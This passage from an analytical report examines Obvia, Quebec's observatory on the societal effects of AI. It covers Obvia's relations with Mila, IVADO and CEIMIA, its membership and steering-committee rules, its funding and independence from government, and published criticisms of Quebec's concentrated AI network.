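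According to Obvia's published summary, Plusquellec also called in his opening speech for Quebec's main AI bodies, including Obvia, Mila and IVADO, to present themselves to the rest of the world as a united group. This was a statement of goodwill that did not commit any of them to anything.

### Mila and the Expert Centre in AI and Education

Obvia, Mila and IVADO are partners in the Expert Centre in AI and Education, an initiative of Quebec's education ministry that helps public schools develop AI and use it responsibly. Three education organisations are also partners. Obvia and Mila don't need an agreement with each other to take part.

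Obvia's page about the centre lists seven researchers, including Langlois. All seven work at universities or colleges, and none is listed with a Mila affiliation. Two of them, Nadia Naffi and Ann-Louise Davidson, have also led Obvia's research on education, with Davidson filling in during Naffi's leave. Obvia thus seems to contribute expertise in teaching and the social effects of AI, while Mila's strength is in the technology. The page gives neither a starting date nor a budget, so it is hard to judge how much work the centre does.

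There seems to be no public record of a research fund that Obvia and Mila jointly finance. Dilhac's chair is an appointment at Mila under the federal AI strategy, so it doesn't count as one. His work may bring the two institutions closer even if they make no joint decisions.

### CEIMIA

When the governments of Canada and Quebec announced CEIMIA on 15 June 2020, they said the centre would work with Obvia, the federal AI advisory council, the industry body Forum IA Québec and other experts. According to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020), the purpose was to strengthen innovation and the commercialisation of AI.

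That was a strange role for a network that studies the effects of AI on society. It also suited CEIMIA poorly, because the Paris centre covered innovation and commercialisation. CEIMIA's own subjects were responsible AI and data governance, on which Obvia had far more to offer. The announcement mentioned no joint project or budget for the two, and they seem to have made no later agreement.

The closest thing to joint work on record is the Simuvaction student simulation. Obvia's report on the event lists a CEIMIA manager, which suggests that the centre contributed to it. This is a much smaller tie than the regular collaboration the governments had announced.

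Obvia isn't among the partners named in *CEIMIA in Action* (Séguin, 2025), which reviews the centre's work from April to September 2025. In those six months, CEIMIA co-hosted an international workshop in Tokyo, organised a G7 workshop with the Canadian government and held a webinar with support from Google.org. Obvia also doesn't appear in CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), about a meeting in Brazil that CEIMIA led with the centres in Paris and Tokyo.

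Individual Obvia researchers may still have attended such events, and a short workshop account can leave out minor contributors. But CEIMIA does work with other Quebec bodies on responsible AI. It partnered with IVADO and Future Earth Canada on the good practices for buying AI systems. Obvia, which has studied AI in public administration since 2019, would have been a natural fourth partner.

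## Who does what, and how independent is Obvia?

Mila develops AI, IVADO funds research on it and helps organisations apply it, and Obvia studies its effects on society. Obvia's rules bar institutions that mainly develop AI from membership but give outside organisations four of the eleven votes on its steering committee. On paper, Obvia's choice of research is fairly well protected from the AI industry. Obvia is less independent of Quebec's government, which pays for its work and often asks for its advice.

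### The rule against AI developers

Under rules Obvia adopted in November 2024, a university, college or research centre can become an institutional member if it is based in Quebec and has recognised expertise on the societal effects of AI. Its primary mission must not be research aimed at developing AI or digital technology. Membership lasts five years and is renewable.

Mila can't meet this condition as long as machine learning research is its main purpose. IVADO's case is less clear because it also trains people and passes on results, but it would have to argue that developing AI is not its primary mission. Either can be a partner, as IVADO has been since 2021.

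The rule applies to Mila as an institution, not to the people who work there. Regular research members of Obvia need a doctorate and a post at a university or college, so a Université de Montréal professor who also belongs to Mila can join. The universities behind Mila and IVADO can also be institutional members because they do much more than develop AI.

A similar rule covers Obvia's scientific committee, which sets the research strategy and decides on funding programmes. Nobody whose main activity is research to develop AI may sit on it. A computer scientist who mostly studies privacy could presumably join, but one who mostly designs language models could not. Among the scientific directors on the executive committee, the rule applies only to the director of research, who sits on both committees. Partners have no seats on the scientific committee, and this is probably Obvia's best protection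 against a company steering its grants.

Obvia was less careful about these distinctions at the start. The launch slides from the Scientifique en chef du Québec list Mila, IVADO, Google, IBM, the Montreal start-up Element AI, a public-sector union and Quebec's access-to-information commission together as "members and partners". The slides don't show which were members.

### Four votes out of eleven

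The steering committee approves Obvia's budget and strategy and appoints its directors. Its eleven votes belong to:

- one delegate from the managing institution, Université Laval
- three delegates from member universities
- two delegates from member colleges
- four delegates from strategic partners and other stakeholders
- a chair who represents neither a member institution nor a partner

The six academic delegates have a majority if they all attend and agree. But the quorum is half the voting delegates plus one, or seven when rounded up. If only seven delegates attended a meeting, including all four from partners and stakeholders, those four could outvote the other three.

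The four could also block an executive director's dismissal, which requires two-thirds of the committee, or eight votes. The committee chooses the four on the executive director's proposal, so executive directors help select the people who could later protect them from dismissal.

Mila, IVADO or a technology company could hold one of these seats. The rules don't name the current delegates. A partner can't receive money directly from Obvia, but it could help decide the budget and who leads the network. It could also pay Obvia for a piece of work.

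Obvia has some safeguards for such cases. The executive director must tell the scientific and steering committees the amount and purpose of any paid partnership. Obvia must also publish the partner's name, the nature and purpose of the work and a budget range, unless the steering committee expressly allows an exception. A committee on ethics and interests can advise on whether an organisation qualifies for membership. However, the rules have no procedure for delegates to withdraw from votes about their own organisation, and partners have votes on the steering committee, which can waive disclosure.

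### Why Laval still leads

In 2018, Université Laval promised that the role of managing institution would rotate, but the 2024 rules don't include a rotation. Those rules require Laval's representative to sign Obvia's contracts along with the executive director. The current grant runs until 2028, so the managing institution seems unlikely to change before then.

The executive director is by definition the main applicant for the FRQ grant, so who holds the post depends largely on who wins the grant. The director's term lasts five years and the rules set no limit on the number of terms, whereas steering committee delegates can serve at most two four-year terms.

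The failure to rotate the managing institution concentrates power at one university, but it may also have kept Obvia at some distance from Montreal's AI institutions. Université de Montréal, an obvious candidate to take over, helped found both Mila and IVADO. If it had taken over, a university with a large stake in AI development would have housed Obvia's office and accounted for its grant.

### Where the work overlaps

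If a hospital wanted software to decide which patients a doctor should see first, researchers at Mila might improve the underlying model, and IVADO might help the hospital introduce it. Obvia's researchers might then study whether nurses feel free to overrule the software and whether it makes some patients wait longer. In practice, the three roles are harder to separate than in this example.

Mila has long been involved in policy. It worked with Algora Lab on the 2020 UNESCO consultation, and Yoshua Bengio has co-chaired the federal government's AI advisory council. IVADO's R3AI programme also covers responsible AI. If IVADO spent only a tenth of the programme's $124.5 million on social and ethical questions, that would be more than four-fifths of Obvia's current five-year grant.

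These bodies can work closely together, as they did on a study of AI training. Forum IA Québec and a Montreal network of colleges and universities commissioned it from CIRANO, in collaboration with Obvia. *Analyse comparative d'écosystèmes en IA* (De Marcellis-Warin, Durand and Lhuisset, 2022) compares 13 places where AI research and business are concentrated, from Massachusetts to Singapore. Representatives of Mila, IVADO and Obvia attended the project's follow-up meetings. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, who led the study, headed CIRANO and co-directed Obvia's monitoring and surveys. Réjean Roy, who helped coordinate the follow-up committee for Forum IA Québec, had been Obvia's deputy director at its launch.

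De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues found that companies often saw the large number of organisations in Quebec's AI sector as an obstacle. They also recommended promoting courses in responsible AI as a distinctive feature of Quebec's training. This advice is useful for a university that wants to attract students, but it also makes ethics part of how the province markets itself.

Obvia has worked most closely with government on digital identity. Lyse Langlois sat on an advisory committee of Quebec's cybersecurity and digital ministry, and according to Saba and Langlois, she and other Obvia researchers helped draft a bill on a national digital identity. Four researchers also submitted a public brief on the bill to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. The National Assembly passed the bill that October. Obvia now leads the Quebec research committee that is applying UNESCO's method for assessing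 how ready a government is to use AI ethically.

Such work gives researchers a chance to improve a law before it passes. It also makes it harder for Obvia to judge the result as an outsider, because reviewing the digital identity system would partly mean reviewing its own advice.

### The October 2025 submission

Saba and Langlois wrote Obvia's submission to the federal consultation on national AI priorities. It focuses on speeding up the safe adoption of AI and building public trust. Only 12.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2025, which the submission treats as a problem to solve. It also cites a survey in which 40% of Canadians thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China.

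The submission then sets out seven priorities:

1. bring the social sciences into the governance of AI
2. develop people's skills and knowledge
3. require environmentally responsible governance
4. base ethical governance on citizen participation
5. protect Canadian culture and media and make them easier to find online
6. protect data and make public digital projects transparent
7. make Canada a leader in disclosure standards

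Some of the advice would constrain companies. For example, Saba and Langlois want environmental criteria in public tenders and stronger rules on the use of AI to produce and spread information. They recommend a mix of legislation and voluntary measures for AI at work.

They also describe Obvia as an independent voice and ask the federal government to strengthen independent research bodies "such as Obvia". The same document says that Obvia was created on the initiative of Quebec's government. Both can be true, since public money can pay for independent research, but a network that depends on one provincial funder has reason to be careful when it criticises the province. The FRQ may send a non-voting observer to the steering committee, but its real power comes from the grant.

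### Who works on extreme risks?

Some researchers worry that AI could harm or kill very large numbers of people, for example if someone used it to develop a biological weapon or if humans lost control of a powerful system. In Quebec, the main work on these risks is connected to Bengio. Researchers at Mila study AI alignment, and in June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that can explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

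Obvia does much less on extreme risks. None of the seven priorities in its federal submission deals with them, and the nearest topics are disinformation, deepfakes and cybersecurity. In her foreword to Obvia's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025), Langlois does mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. She credits it with starting a debate but notes that experts' reactions differed.

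Obvia once had a possible route into this field through the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre known for its work on threats to human survival. When Obvia launched, it listed the institute among its partners from outside Quebec. The institute closed in 2024, and the partnership seems to have had little influence on Obvia's research.

The division makes sense for technical work, because a network of mostly social scientists won't design a safer model. But extreme risks also raise institutional questions, such as how an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw can report it and when a government can stop a release. Obvia has experts in law, work and public administration who could study both questions, but neither is among its stated priorities.

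### A "tightly knit" network

Colleret and Gingras, two researchers at Université du Québec à Montréal, made the best-known criticism of Quebec's AI institutions in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (2020). They argued that a small group had gained control over most publicly funded AI initiatives. They used network analysis software to map who sat with whom on government advisory committees and on the boards of the main research and technology transfer organisations, as of September 2019.

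The map linked two people if they served on the same body. Bengio had links to 77 of the 88 people on it. The businesswoman Hélène Desmarais and Martha Crago, a vice-principal of McGill University, came next with 43 each.

These figures measure shared membership, which is only a rough guide to influence. Someone who joins a committee of 20 gains 19 links, even if they never speak. Bengio was only an observer on the committee that advised Quebec on its AI strategy, but the map still includes his links there. His score does show that he was present almost everywhere people were making decisions about AI.

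The evidence about that advisory committee is stronger. In 2018 the committee recommended that Quebec invest $80 million in Mila, with $15 million of it dependent on meeting milestones. One co-chair, Pierre Boivin, also chaired Mila's board. The other, Guy Breton, was rector of Université de Montréal, one of Mila's founding universities. Colleret and Gingras write that this broke no law but could look like a conflict of interest. In a small field, a government will often have to seek expert advice from people with a stake in it, but it can choose other people to chair the committee.

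They also added up the public money announced for AI in Quebec since 2016, which came to at least $960.3 million. The total covers federal and provincial funds, including loans and investments as well as grants. For instance, $99 million of the money for Element AI, which Bengio had co-founded, was an investment by the Caisse de dépôt et placement, which manages Quebec's public pension funds. The table compares some of the largest amounts with Obvia's first grant, which Colleret and Gingras did not count.

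| Recipient | Public money announced | When announced |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, an industry consortium | $290 million | 2017–2018 |
| Mila | $144 million | 2017 |
| Element AI | $137 million | 2018–2019 |
| IVADO and IVADO Labs, its technology transfer arm | $129.5 million | 2016–2019 |
| Obvia | $7.5 million | 2018 |

Obvia's grant equals less than 1% of the $960.3 million. The comparison is rough, because the grant covered five years while the other commitments lasted one to seven, but the different periods can't explain such a large gap. Governments were paying far more to develop and spread AI than to study its effects through Obvia.

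Obvia's absence from the map is weak evidence of independence, because Colleret and Gingras didn't include Obvia's committees in their data. Among the people on the map, Breton had backed the Declaration as rector, and Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector of the same university and secretary of Mila's board, had supported the observatory project behind Obvia.

The study mentions Obvia only once and doesn't discuss the Declaration. In 2019, Element AI held a cocktail party for politicians at Quebec's National Assembly, with an ice cream bar and a ping-pong tournament. The company was on Obvia's launch list and was lobbying the provincial government at the time. Colleret and Gingras took some of their details about the party from an Obvia promotional brochure that reported the invitation. The brochure was a poor choice for a body that was supposed to examine the industry from outside, though it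 doesn't prove that the company influenced any research.

### Do ethics bodies take the place of law?

Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas (2019) make a different criticism in *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec ?*, written for the Montreal research institute IRIS. They treat the Declaration and the observatory as parts of the same policy. They accept that ethical reflection matters, but argue that consultations and observatories draw attention away from the laws needed to control companies, and that observing harm after it happens takes the place of rules that could prevent it.

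They quote Christine Saint-Pierre, a former Quebec minister, who said the observatory would "rassurer la population" (reassure the public). They also argue that a reputation for ethics helps Montreal attract investors and gives its companies a seal of approval. The later recommendation to market responsible AI courses fits this argument.

*Sciences et dissonances*, a later sociological report on Canadian AI research by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues, takes the criticism further by describing closer ties than the 2019 map could show. It reports that Bengio was a co-applicant on the research proposal that led to Obvia, and that Langlois had served on the board of Forum IA Québec. Both had also belonged to the scientific team behind the Declaration, as had Joëlle Pineau, who divided her time between McGill and Meta's AI laboratory in Montreal.

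Chartier-Edwards and colleagues also argue that Obvia's publications make AI seem normal and inevitable. Their main example is an Obvia report that describes AI as changing how our world is organised. That one phrase is weak evidence, since a severe critic of AI could have written it too. The emphasis on adoption in the 2025 submission would have been a better example. They also say that the Declaration's scientific committee consisted largely of people who stood to gain from AI, although its chair, Dilhac, is a philosopher.

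Obvia's own researchers have since made some of the same points as its critics. In the 2025 status report, Langlois warns that ethics frameworks without training and accountability can become "merely cosmetic". The chapter on law criticises Quebec for passing few laws on digital technology, and argues that companies and governments too often use calls for public participation to limit state action. Obvia published these criticisms with FRQ money, which suggests that its funding doesn't prevent it from criticising policy in general terms. A critical study of a particular programme on which it had advised would be stronger evidence of its independence.

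Quebec has also passed at least one demanding law, its 2021 privacy reform known as Law 25. It has provisions on profiling and automated decisions, and the status report describes it as stricter than European law in some respects. Having an observatory therefore didn't stop the province from legislating, although it still has no general law on AI.

The critics are also fairly closely connected. Colleret and Gingras thank Lomazzi and Lavoie-Moore for the draft that gave them the idea for their study, and Chartier-Edwards and colleagues cite Colleret and Gingras. Like Obvia, the centre that published the 2020 study receives support from the FRQ. The three works are therefore less independent of one another than they might appear, though this doesn't refute any of their findings.

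### What has changed since 2020

The network has changed since 2019. The American company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI in November 2020 for about $230 million, and Breton's term as rector ended that year. Bengio, the most connected person in the network, handed over the scientific leadership of Mila in 2025 and now concentrates on LawZero. He has become one of the best-known people warning about AI.

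Colleret and Gingras wrongly expected the excitement about AI to fade, as it had for nanotechnology, and leave behind a useful but much less impressive technology. AI has advanced far beyond what sceptics expected in 2020. Their criticism of how Quebec chose its advisers doesn't depend on that forecast and, if anything, matters more now that the decisions involve a more powerful technology.

They also complained of secrecy. By January 2020, neither IVADO Labs nor Scale AI had filed financial reports with the federal corporate registry, and Quebec's economy ministry refused to release the ones it held, saying they contained commercial information. Obvia's disclosure rule for paid partnerships sets a better standard, if its steering committee seldom grants exceptions.
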